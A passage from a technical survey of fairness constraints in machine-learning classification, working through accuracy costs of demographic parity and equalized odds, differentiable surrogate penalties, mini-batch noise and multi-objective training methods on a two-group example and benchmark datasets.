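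These steps ignore how well the data predict the label. With equalized odds as the only constraint, for instance, they allow a table with no errors. Kim and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a loss relative to the best classifier the data allow, and they offer a second version tied to an existing model. It limits each group's true and false positive rates to those achievable by randomly mixing four options: follow the model, reverse it, label everyone positive, or label everyone negative. The two-group example needs this version because its signal is wrong 20% of the time.

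Kim and colleagues applied the model-specific version to Adult, with equalized odds as the only constraint. Accuracy began to fall only when the remaining gap, measured in squared differences, was below 0.01. They also report that imposing both metrics cut the best attainable accuracy by more than 60% on two synthetic datasets, to 0.392 on one of them. These figures cannot be optimal, because giving everyone the more common label satisfies both metrics exactly and is right at least half the time. The error also casts doubt on their finding, from the same data, that accuracy was more sensitive to equalized odds than to demographic parity when each had its own penalty strength.

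Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also optimise over error rates, starting from an existing model. They find the best pair of error rates for each group under demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, then change as few of the model's labels as possible to reach them.

### The two-group example, one requirement at a time

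The table gives the most accurate classifier under each set of exact requirements. In each cell with two numbers, the first is for group A and the second for group B.

| Requirements | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Accuracy by group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or equalized odds alone | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 |
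| Demographic parity | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.764 |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.60 |

Requiring equalized odds does not reduce accuracy, because the signal is equally accurate in both groups. Requiring demographic parity alone reduces accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, all from group A. Of the 120 people in group A who lose their positive label, 96 are truly positive and 24 are not. Group A's true positive rate falls to 304/500 = 0.608 and its false positive rate to 76/500 = 0.152, so the equalized odds gap is 0.192 + 0.048 = 0.24.

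Adding equal opportunity rules out that solution, because the true positive rates now differ. Let T be the common true positive rate and q the common selection rate. Counting the correct decisions in both groups gives

overall accuracy = 0.6 + 0.8T − q

A higher T improves accuracy only if q does not rise too much with it, and group A's signal determines how low q can be for a given T. Up to T = 0.8, the lowest possible selection rate is 0.625T, so accuracy rises with T. Above 0.8, the classifier must also select people in group A with a negative signal, so each further 0.01 of T adds 0.025 to q and accuracy falls. Accuracy is therefore highest at T = 0.8 and q = 0.5, where it is 0.6 + 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.74. This is the classifier described earlier, which gives group B 120 more false positives. Equalising the false positive rates instead of the true positive rates also gives 0.74, but group A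 loses 120 true positives and group B keeps its original labels.

Under demographic parity and full equalized odds, the earlier proof leaves only classifiers whose true and false positive rates both equal q. Such a classifier is right about half of group A whatever q is, and about 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) of group B. The average is

overall accuracy = 0.6 − 0.2q

Accuracy is highest at q = 0, where the classifier rejects everyone. Without any information about individuals, only the overall base rate of 0.40 matters, so a positive prediction is wrong more often than right. If more than half of people were truly positive, the most accurate classifier would accept everyone.

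Requiring both demographic parity and equalized odds lowers accuracy by 20 points, although demographic parity alone lowers it by only 3.6 and equalized odds alone does not lower it. The loss is smaller with demographic parity alone because the classifier can meet it by making the groups' error rates unequal, which equalized odds forbids. Once both are required, adding other requirements that a constant label satisfies, such as equal accuracy among truly negative people, does not lower accuracy further.

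Allowing a small gap raises accuracy considerably. Suppose the developer halves the demographic parity gap to 0.06 instead of closing it. If equalized odds must stay exact, the difference between the true and false positive rates must fall to 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. The best way to do this is the method described earlier, which labels a random half of each group negative and follows the signal for the rest. Accuracy is then 0.65 in group A and 0.75 in group B, or 0.70 overall.

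If the developer also allows an equalized odds gap of 0.12, removing 60 positive labels from group A is enough. This reduces the number of correct decisions by 36, to 1,564 of 2,000, for an accuracy of 0.782. The two classifiers have the same demographic parity gap, but their accuracies differ by more than eight percentage points.

The accuracy lost to demographic parity therefore depends on what else the developer enforces. Reducing the demographic parity gap by 0.01 lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points with no other requirement, 0.5 points with exact equal opportunity, and 1.67 points with exact equalized odds.

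### What makes the cost large or small

Adding a constraint or tightening a tolerance can never raise the best achievable accuracy, because it removes classifiers from the set the developer can choose from and adds none. This applies only to the optimum, and only to accuracy measured against the recorded labels, which may be biased. A trained model that is not at the optimum may become more accurate on new data when a developer adds a fairness penalty, for instance because the penalty reduces overfitting.

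The size of the base-rate difference matters in an unexpected way. The next table shows the same calculation for two variations on the example, one where group B's base rate is 0.45 instead of 0.30, and one where the base rates are unchanged but the signal is always right.

| Requirements | Original example | Group B's base rate is 0.45 | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or equalized odds alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
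| Demographic parity | 0.764 | 0.791 | 0.90 |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | 0.74 | 0.785 | 0.90 |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.60 |

Bringing the base rates closer together removes almost all the accuracy loss from demographic parity alone. Under exact equality on both metrics, however, accuracy falls even further, because a constant label is right less often when the overall base rate is near one half. If the base rates became exactly equal, the original classifier would meet both metrics and accuracy would return to 0.80. A developer who requires exact equality on both metrics therefore takes nearly the full accuracy loss even when the base rates differ only slightly. With tolerances, the loss depends on the size of the difference. In the second column, a demographic parity tolerance of 0.03 is enough to keep the full 0.80 under exact equalized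 odds.

Better data do not remove the loss either, since demographic parity alone lowers accuracy by 10 points with a perfect signal, instead of 3.6. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. With the perfect signal, they add up to exactly that minimum, 0.20. The limit gives both groups equal weight, so it can hide a small group's losses. If group B were only 10% of the population, a perfectly informed classifier could meet demographic parity while losing two points of accuracy overall, but all the errors would be in group B, where 20% of predictions would be wrong.

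Equalized odds, by contrast, does not rule out a perfect classifier, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes. It lowers accuracy when the most accurate classifier errs differently in the two groups, for example because one group's data are less informative.

More generally, a metric doesn't reduce accuracy if the most accurate unconstrained classifier already meets it. Menon and Williamson describe this for demographic parity and equal opportunity in terms of alignment. If the features that predict the label are weak predictors of group membership, the unconstrained classifier already has a small gap, and only a tolerance stricter than that gap reduces accuracy. When an outcome is so rare that nobody's η exceeds 1/2, the most accurate classifier labels everyone negative and satisfies both metrics. A bank or a hospital would not want that classifier, which suggests that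 accuracy is the wrong measure there. Zeng and colleagues extend their thresholds to cases where false positives and false negatives are not equally harmful, by replacing the 1/2 with a number that reflects the harm of each.

Zeng and colleagues also proved that the best achievable error is a convex function of the tolerance, so each further equal reduction in a gap lowers accuracy at least as much as the one before. When η varies smoothly between people, the first reductions barely lower accuracy, because the classifier changes the labels of people whose η is close to 1/2. In the two-group example, η takes only two values in each group, so the accuracy lost per unit of reduction changes in steps. If demographic parity already holds exactly, reducing the equalized odds gap from 0.24 to 0.17 lowers the best accuracy from 0.764 to 0.74, and removing the remaining 0.17 lowers it by another 14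 points.

### Optimal frontiers in 2026 research

In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the best achievable trade-off from data. Their method needs only each person's group and an estimate of η, not the features. It uses one part of the data to set the group thresholds and the other to measure error and the fairness gap, and repeats this for different values of t. On Adult, with η estimated by logistic regression, their curve showed lower error than every fairness method they compared it with. A developer can use such a curve to see how far a trained model is from the optimum, but its accuracy depends on the estimates of η. An overconfident model makes the best achievable error look lower than it is. The estimates also cover demographic parity and equal opportunity only one at a time.

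Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied how much accuracy a developer regains by relaxing a demographic parity constraint. The gain is the sum of |2η − 1| over the people whose labels change back, divided by the size of the population. In the two-group example, relaxing the tolerance from 0 to 0.06 restores the positive labels of 60 people in group A, which raises accuracy by 60 × 0.6 / 2,000 = 0.018, from 0.764 to 0.782. A small relaxation regains more accuracy when many people are close to the threshold of the strictest classifier. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train a model's internal features so that more people fall near that threshold, and the developer can adjust the tolerance later without retraining.

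*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) measures violations of equalized odds with mutual information, as Hertweck and Räz did, and utility as the information the prediction carries about the true label. Xu proved that the best trade-off curve is concave if the developer may choose between predictors at random and reveal which one was used, and that mixing two predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to any point on the curve. As the violation approaches zero, each further reduction of the same size therefore lowers the best achievable utility by at least as much as the one before.

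Xu also worked out when equalized odds must reduce accuracy. Suppose that every true label can occur in every group and that, among people with the same true label, the other features are unrelated to the group. Under these conditions, a predictor that meets equalized odds exactly can't be more informative than the best predictor that ignores group membership, so equalized odds reduces accuracy only if knowing the group would improve prediction. The two-group example meets these conditions, and knowing the group does not improve accuracy in it, which is consistent with equalized odds not reducing accuracy there.

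In Xu's experiments on Bank, a dataset of about 45,000 records, utility stayed high until the fairness violation was very small and then dropped steeply, so a developer could keep nearly all the utility by accepting a tiny violation. The paper does not consider demographic parity, so these results don't show how much utility remains when both metrics apply.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general result. It covers any number of classes and groups and any set of linear fairness constraints, so it can handle demographic parity and equalized odds together. The best classifier starts with the probability that each class is correct, adjusts these scores for each constraint using that constraint's own weight, and chooses the class with the highest score, breaking ties at random. For demographic parity, the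 adjustment depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group compared with that group's share of the population, so no one's group has to be known for certain.

The weights come from a separate optimisation problem. Zhang and colleagues make it easier to solve by adding a term that favours less certain predictions, which replaces the abrupt choice of the highest score with probabilities that vary smoothly. A solution always exists for these two metrics, because giving everyone the same class satisfies both. With two classes, different base rates and no violations allowed, no classifier can do better than that. With three or more classes, an informative classifier may satisfy both metrics exactly, for the same reason as in the earlier exam example, so the optimum can be better than giving everyone the same class.

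## Turning each metric into a penalty that training can minimise

Thresholds and linear programs adjust a classifier after it has been trained. To make fairness influence training itself, a developer has to add a penalty to the loss, but neither the demographic parity gap nor the equalized odds gap works as that penalty.

Training algorithms use gradient descent, which computes how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A selection rate is the share of people whose scores are above a threshold. A slight change in the parameters shifts everyone's score slightly but usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When someone does cross, the rate jumps and has no gradient at that point. True and false positive rates behave the same way. In the two-group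 example, the demographic parity gap usually stays at 0.12 after a small change, which gives the algorithm no direction to move in.

Developers therefore replace the yes/no decision with a surrogate, a smooth function of the score. Each surrogate gives a penalty for each metric. The demographic parity penalty compares all of group A with all of group B. The equalized odds penalty makes that comparison separately among truly positive people and truly negative people, then adds the results.

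### Differences in mean scores

The simplest surrogate is the predicted probability itself. Write m for a group's mean predicted probability, m¹ for the mean among its truly positive members and m⁰ for the mean among its truly negative members. The penalties are

demographic parity: |m_A − m_B|

equalized odds: |m¹_A − m¹_B| + |m⁰_A − m⁰_B|

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) use a variant in *fairret*, a PyTorch library of such penalties. They divide each group's mean by the overall mean and penalise the distance from 1. Without this division, a model could reduce the penalty by lowering all its scores in proportion.

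Equal mean scores do not imply equal selection rates. Suppose a model trained on the two-group example gives these scores and labels everyone above 0.5 positive:

| | Score with a positive signal | Score with a negative signal | Mean score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 (500 people) | 0.30 (500 people) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 0.81 (380 people) | 0.31 (620 people) | 0.50 | 0.38 |

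The demographic parity penalty is zero, but the gap is 0.12. Truly positive people have a mean score of 0.62 in group A and 0.71 in group B, and truly negative people have mean scores of 0.38 and 0.41, so the equalized odds penalty is 0.12 although the equalized odds gap is zero. A developer who looked only at the penalties would wrongly conclude that the model meets demographic parity and violates equalized odds.

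*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) reports the same kind of failure in several published methods. Some of these use the raw score, which can be any number and is positive when the model predicts the positive label. Adding a constant to everyone's raw score changes who gets selected but not the difference in means, so the penalty stays the same. In a test on 1,000 people from Adult, tightening the limit on the difference in means did not change the real gap unless Lohaus and colleagues also forced the model to be simple. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by moving a few people's scores a long way.

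Raw scores have no upper limit, so extreme values can dominate the mean. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that logistic models gave such outlying scores to 7.6% of the test data on Adult, 5.1% on COMPAS and 0.8% on Bank. The models labelled almost all of these outliers positive.

Current work still uses the mean-score penalty under other names. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of dependence. This version is the squared covariance between group and score, which for two groups is proportional to the squared difference in mean scores.

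### Smooth approximations of the decision

A steeper surrogate comes closer to counting decisions. Yao and colleagues pass the raw score f through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−wf)), which rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold, more steeply for larger w. The penalties compare the groups' means of this function instead of their mean probabilities. If every person's value is within γ of 0 or 1, on the side that matches their label, and the demographic parity penalty is at most ε, then the real gap is at most (ε + γ) / (1 − γ), which is 0.074 when ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.05. Yao and colleagues state a tighter limit, ε/2 + γ, but it cannot be right, because the penalty becomes the gap itself as γ approaches zero, and a gap of at most ε can still exceed ε/2.

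In experiments on Adult, COMPAS and Bank, the adjustable sigmoid gave smaller demographic parity gaps than three surrogates without an upper limit, and its results varied less between runs. If w is very large, the sigmoid becomes flat almost everywhere and its gradient vanishes, which brings back the original problem.

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero:

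t(f) = tanh(c × max(0, f))

The demographic parity penalty is the difference between the groups' means of t(f). The equalized odds penalty compares these means separately for truly positive and truly negative people. Padh and colleagues proved that, for each fixed score, t(f) approaches the yes/no decision as c goes to infinity. This doesn't guarantee that t(f) is close to the decision at c = 3, the value they used, where someone just above the threshold with f = 0.1 counts as only 0.29 of a selection.

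Still, the approximation works well on the scores in the table above. With f as the log-odds of each score, the demographic parity penalty is 0.114, close to the real gap of 0.12, and the equalized odds penalty is 0.012 instead of 0.12. Its weakness is that its gradient is zero for everyone below the threshold, so the penalty can affect rejected people's scores only through parameters they share with others. It can directly lower the scores of people just above the threshold in the group with more selections.

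Lohaus and colleagues train with a convex fairness penalty of a given strength, measure the real gap, and adjust the strength by binary search until the gap is close to zero, so they do not rely on the surrogate being accurate. They prove that under mild conditions the real gap changes continuously with the strength, which means the search can find such a strength. The proof requires a strongly convex training problem, so it does not cover ordinary neural networks.

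### Distances between whole score distributions

A penalty can compare the groups' entire score distributions instead of their means. If the distributions are identical, selection rates are equal at every threshold, so the loophole in the table disappears. This is stricter than demographic parity because it also penalises differences between scores that lead to the same decision.

These penalties use a kernel, a function k(s, s′) that is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let K_AA be the average kernel value over all pairs of people in group A, K_BB the same for group B, and K_AB the average over pairs with one person from each group. Two common distances are

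maximum mean discrepancy, squared: K_AA + K_BB − 2K_AB

Cauchy–Schwarz divergence: log K_AA + log K_BB − 2 log K_AB

Both distances are zero when the distributions match. For the scores in the table, with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, they are 0.064 and 0.118. For equalized odds, the developer computes the distance between the two groups' scores for members whose true label is positive, does the same for members whose true label is negative, and adds the two.

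*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several penalties on datasets including Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, using ten random splits of each dataset. The next table gives the results on Adult for men and women, in percent and percentage points. All the penalties target demographic parity. The maximum mean discrepancy here compares the network's internal features instead of its scores.

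| Penalty | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in mean scores | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

On Adult, the mean-score penalty nearly closed the demographic parity gap between men and women but more than doubled the difference in their true positive rates. The same happened between men and women on ACSIncome, but not between racial groups on either dataset. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced both gaps in all these cases, but that does not mean it achieved equalized odds. Base rates on Adult differ by about 0.2 between men and women, so by the earlier identity, an informative model that nearly closes both gaps must have a higher false positive rate for women.

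The reason for its advantage is unclear. Liu and colleagues point to a proof that, for normal distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common distance. But a smaller value does not make a divergence a better penalty, because the developer can multiply the divergence by any fairness strength, and a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence does not guarantee a small Kullback–Leibler one. The results also depend on the fairness strength. On Adult, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the demographic parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it further to 0.1 made fairness markedly worse.

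*ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (2025) reports that another distribution penalty, based on maximum mean discrepancy, had difficulty reducing demographic parity violations below a certain level.

### Mutual information

Mutual information, which Hertweck and Räz used as a penalty on logistic regression, measures how much a person's predicted label reveals about their group. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use

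demographic parity: I(G; Ŷ)

equalized odds: λ₀ × I(G; Ŷ | Y = 0) + λ₁ × I(G; Ŷ | Y = 1)

where λ₀ and λ₁ set the weights of the false positive and true positive parts. The formulas work unchanged for any number of groups and classes, including combinations such as race and sex together. Monnier and colleagues tested the method for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy, but not for equalized odds.

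Mutual information between the group and the actual decision would detect the gap in the numerical case. But decisions have no useful gradient, so Monnier and colleagues estimate the probabilities from predicted scores. They use a group's mean score as its probability of a positive label. For a binary label, the penalty is then zero whenever the groups' mean scores are equal, so it has the same loophole as the simplest penalty.

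Mutual information also has a different scale from the gap in selection rates. If groups of equal size have selection rates of 0.50 and 0.38, the gap is 0.12 but the mutual information is only 0.0073 (using natural logarithms). Halving the gap cuts the mutual information to about a quarter, so the push towards fairness weakens as the gap closes. Monnier and colleagues warn that raw values are not comparable between fairness metrics and suggest dividing by the entropy of the predicted label, a measure of its uncertainty.

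### Noise in small batches

Computing a gradient on all the training data is slow, so training algorithms usually use a mini-batch, a small random sample that changes at every step. Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues, in *Enforcing Fairness via Constraint Injection with FaUCI*, describe the calculation for the mean-score penalties:

1. Compute the model's mean score over the whole batch. For equalized odds, compute one mean for the truly positive people and one for the truly negative people.
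2. Compute the same means within each group.
3. Take the absolute difference between each group's mean and the matching overall mean, multiply by the group's weight, and add the results.

Demographic parity splits the batch into two cells, one per group, and needs no true labels. Equalized odds also splits each group by true label, and some of the resulting four cells may be nearly empty. In the Adult dataset, about a third of the people are women, and about 11% of the women have the positive label, which means they earned more than $50,000. A batch of 64 therefore contains about two women with a positive label on average, and roughly one batch in eleven contains none, which leaves the true positive rate for women undefined.

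Even with balanced groups, small cells produce gaps by chance that do not exist in the population. The next table gives the average gap in a batch when the real gap is zero. It assumes equal numbers from each group and the base rates of the two-group example. The classifier selects 44% of each group in the demographic parity column and has the example's true and false positive rates in the other column.

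| Batch size | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.029 |

These figures are for yes/no decisions. Mean scores vary less, but the equalized odds penalty is still noisier than the demographic parity penalty because it adds two differences, each computed from fewer examples.

This error remains after averaging over many batches, because an absolute value turns chance differences in either direction into a positive penalty. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that the penalties it studies have this kind of bias, which suggests that their batch gradients are biased too. If the penalty is the squared difference in mean scores, its expected value is the true squared difference plus a term that grows with the variance of scores within each group. Training can reduce this term by making everyone's scores more alike,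 which makes the classifier less informative.

The simplest remedy is to use larger batches. Magnini and colleagues, who used batches of 500, note that they make the fairness estimate more accurate but slow training. Another remedy is a penalty whose gradient can be estimated without bias from a small batch. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) introduced one called FERMI and tested it for demographic parity on Adult with batches of 1 to 64. With batches of four, FERMI's trade-off between accuracy and fairness almost matched its full-data result. The competing methods could not beat a naive baseline at a batch size of one.

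*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) constrains the groups' losses, which are already continuous, so it doesn't need a surrogate for the classifier's decisions. Equal losses are a different requirement from demographic parity or equalized odds, so a developer still has to measure both gaps after training.

The demographic parity and equalized odds penalties differ in scale and in how noisy they are, so giving them equal weights does not give them equal influence on training.

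### An early method for several metrics at once

Padh and colleagues' MAMO-fair method was an early attempt to train a neural network on several fairness metrics together. They tested demographic parity with equal opportunity, not with full equalized odds, although their software also supports equal false positive rates.

The method treats prediction error and each fairness penalty as separate objectives. To each fairness penalty it adds 0.1 times the prediction loss, because otherwise a classifier that gives everyone the same label would be a perfect solution. On every batch it then takes these steps:

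1. Compute the gradient of each objective and divide it by that objective's value at the start of training, so that objectives with large values do not dominate.
2. Find the weighted average of the gradients that has the smallest length, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The result is the common descent vector.
3. Move the parameters a small step against this vector, which lowers every objective at once if the step is small enough.

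If the shortest average has length zero, no small step can improve all the objectives, and the method has reached a candidate for the Pareto front. The algorithm computes new weights at every step, so the developer does not set them. It tends to give more weight to objectives with small gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is four times as long, the shorter one gets 16/17 of the weight.

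After each pass through the training data, the method saves the current model unless an earlier one is at least as good on every objective. It then uses separate validation data to pick the saved model closest to the ideal point, where every objective would be at its best.

Padh and colleagues used the Adult, COMPAS, 2001 Dutch census and CelebA datasets. The Dutch census task is to predict whether someone's occupation is well paid, and the CelebA task is to predict whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph, using other listed attributes. Each cell gives the result without any fairness objective, then with both.

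| | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.04 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 0.01 |
| Error rate | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.16 |

MAMO-fair lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. The baselines often lost more, but they closed the gaps further. For demographic parity on Adult, Lohaus and colleagues' method reached a gap of 0.00 with an error rate of 0.24, which is what giving everyone the same label would achieve. MAMO-fair stopped at a gap of 0.08 with an error rate of 0.19, so the comparison does not show which method is more accurate at the same gap. Padh and colleagues also copied the baseline results from Lohaus and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the baselines. MAMO-fair was tested on a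 neural network, which at least two of the three baselines do not support.

They attribute the poor results on the Dutch census to the impossibility of meeting demographic parity and error-rate metrics together. However, the impossibility proof applies to full equalized odds, and an informative classifier can meet both demographic parity and equal opportunity. When demographic parity was the only fairness objective, the same method reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.08, again with an error rate of 0.19. The combined run may have failed because of the optimisation, or because closing both gaps would have reduced accuracy more than the method allowed.

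Later work has found weaknesses in MGDA, the family of methods that combine gradients in this way. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) shows that MGDA stops as soon as one objective has a gradient of zero, even if the others could still improve. Padh and colleagues include the prediction loss in each fairness objective, which makes this less likely. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) explains that noise can dominate the gradients of large models and make the common descent vector imprecise. To address this, it averages gradients over recent steps and ignores some parameters when computing the weights.

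*APFEx* (2025) retested MAMO-fair on Adult. With both fairness objectives, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 79.7% for one sensitive attribute and to 80.6% for the other, a larger loss than Padh and colleagues had reported. One version with a single fairness objective averaged 66.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. APFEx's own method reached a fairness gap of exactly zero on one attribute with 76.1% accuracy, about the same as labelling everyone negative.

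No single replacement has emerged. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) compared MGDA on the Adult dataset with three newer ways of combining gradients and with a schedule that mixes them. The schedule beat some of the individual methods but not others. Magnini and colleagues return to a plain sum of the prediction loss and the fairness penalties, with weights that the developer chooses. Their network was 86.7% accurate on Adult without a penalty. With only a demographic parity penalty, it was 85.3% accurate at a violation of at most 0.01 by their measure. With only an equalized odds penalty, it was at least 85.9% accurate at a violation of at most 0.02.

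## The weighted sum and what the mixing weight does

The simplest way to train for both metrics is to add their penalties to the prediction loss. The training algorithm then minimises

prediction loss + λ × [α × demographic parity penalty + (1 − α) × equalized odds penalty]

The fairness strength λ sets how much the two penalties together count relative to prediction error. The mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that strength that goes to demographic parity. Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary classifier. When λ is positive, α = 1 leaves only the demographic parity penalty and α = 0 leaves only the equalized odds penalty.

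In the two-group example, changing α shifts the classifier fairly abruptly from favoring one metric to favoring the other, rather than smoothly.

### One training step

The developer fixes λ and α before training. On each batch, the algorithm computes the gradients of the loss and the two penalties. It multiplies the demographic parity gradient by λα and the equalized odds gradient by λ(1 − α), adds both to the loss gradient, and moves the parameters a small step against the sum.

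If the loss is the error rate and the penalties are the plain gaps, λα is the accuracy the developer would give up per unit reduction in the demographic parity gap. In the two-group example, closing that gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 per unit, so the demographic parity penalty has no effect while λα is below 0.3. With λ = 0.25, even α = 1 leaves the gap at 0.12.

Most classifiers instead minimise cross-entropy, a smooth loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. Cross-entropy does not count errors, so λ no longer has this meaning, and a value that worked for one model and dataset is a poor guide to what will work for another.

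### When the two penalties agree

The earlier identity for selection rates shows when the two gradients point in the same direction. It splits the difference in selection rates into three terms: p_A times the difference in true positive rates, 1 − p_A times the difference in false positive rates, and the base-rate term.

Suppose group A has the higher base rate and the classifier beats guessing, so the base-rate term is positive. If group A also has the higher true and false positive rates, lowering either of its rates reduces both the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap, so training can shrink both at any mixing weight α.

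The two penalties stop pushing in the same direction when the error rates are equal and only the base-rate term remains. Lowering group A's rates below group B's would reduce the demographic parity gap further but increase the equalized odds penalty. This conflict lasts until the selection rates are equal. If the classifier selects group A less often than group B, the penalties push in the same direction again, since raising group A's rates now reduces both gaps. When one of group A's rates is higher than group B's and the other is lower, the penalties may push one rate in the same direction and the other in opposite directions.

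If the algorithm instead shrinks the base-rate term by making the classifier less informative in both groups, only the prediction loss resists.

α matters even when both penalties push a rate in the same direction. Suppose group A's base rate is 0.5 and its true positive rate is too high by both measures. Lowering that rate by 0.01 cuts the equalized odds gap by 0.01 but the demographic parity gap by only 0.005. The combined push on the rate is therefore proportional to λ × (1 − 0.5α), which falls by half as α goes from 0 to 1. A developer who raises α to shrink the demographic parity gap may widen it instead, because the equalized odds penalty pushes the rate down harder for the same weight.

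### The two-group example: a weight that acts as a switch

In the two-group example, the classifier that follows the signal already meets equalized odds, so the two penalties conflict from the start. Here the loss is the error rate, the penalties are the plain gaps, λ = 1, and training is assumed to find the exact minimum.

Consider removing one positive label from group A, chosen at random. Three things change:

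- The demographic parity gap falls by 1/1,000, because group A has 1,000 people.
- The equalized odds gap rises by 1/500, because the person belongs to either the 500 truly positive or the 500 truly negative people in group A.
- The expected number of correct decisions falls by 0.6 out of 2,000, which adds 0.0003 to the error rate.

The change lowers the objective only if

0.001 × α > 0.002 × (1 − α) + 0.0003

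which means α > 0.767. Giving more positive labels to group B becomes worthwhile only at a slightly higher α. The sums are the same for each of the 120 labels that separate the groups, so below 0.767 the best classifier changes none of them, and above it the best classifier changes all 120. At exactly 0.767, every number of changes from 0 to 120 gives the same total, 0.292, and the objective provides no reason to prefer one to another.

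Squaring the gaps removes the switch because the push from each penalty is then proportional to its gap. The push to close one gap weakens as that gap shrinks, and the push to close the other strengthens as that gap grows. The next table compares the two versions.

| Penalties | α | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gaps, λ = 1 | 0 to 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0 |
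| Plain gaps, λ = 1 | 0.77 to 1 | 0.764 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Squared gaps, λ = 5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Squared gaps, λ = 5 | 0.5 | 0.796 | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| Squared gaps, λ = 5 | 0.8 | 0.788 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Squared gaps, λ = 5 | 0.9 | 0.782 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Squared gaps, λ = 5 | 1 | 0.773 | 0.030 | 0.180 |

With squared gaps and α = 0.8, the classifier compromises between the two metrics, leaving both gaps near 0.08. Squaring also keeps either gap from closing completely. Even at α = 1, a demographic parity gap of 0.03 remains, because shrinking so small a gap further would reduce the penalty too little to outweigh the loss of accuracy.

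Raising λ with plain gaps does not produce a compromise either. At α = 0.5, the best classifier follows the signal until λ reaches about 3.3, then rejects everyone, and accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.60 in one jump. Rejecting everyone removes a demographic parity gap of 0.12, which contributes 0.06λ to the objective, and once λ passes this point that reduction outweighs the 0.20 loss in accuracy.

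The jumps are this abrupt because the example contains only four kinds of people. On real data, changing some labels reduces accuracy less than changing others, so the classifier changes over a range of α, though that range may be narrow. A developer who tries only α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 could see three nearly identical models and wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter.

### Why α = 0.5 does not mean equal treatment

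When the penalty uses squared gaps with equal weights, the example ends with a demographic parity gap of 0.108 and an equalized odds gap of 0.024. The classifier has hardly changed from its starting point, and the equal weights have tilted the result heavily towards equalized odds.

One cause is that changing one person's prediction moves a true or false positive rate more than it moves a selection rate. The selection rate changes by one over the size of the group, while the true or false positive rate changes by one over the number of group members with the same true label. On Adult, about 11% of women have the positive label, so changing the prediction for one of these women moves women's true positive rate about nine times as far as their selection rate.

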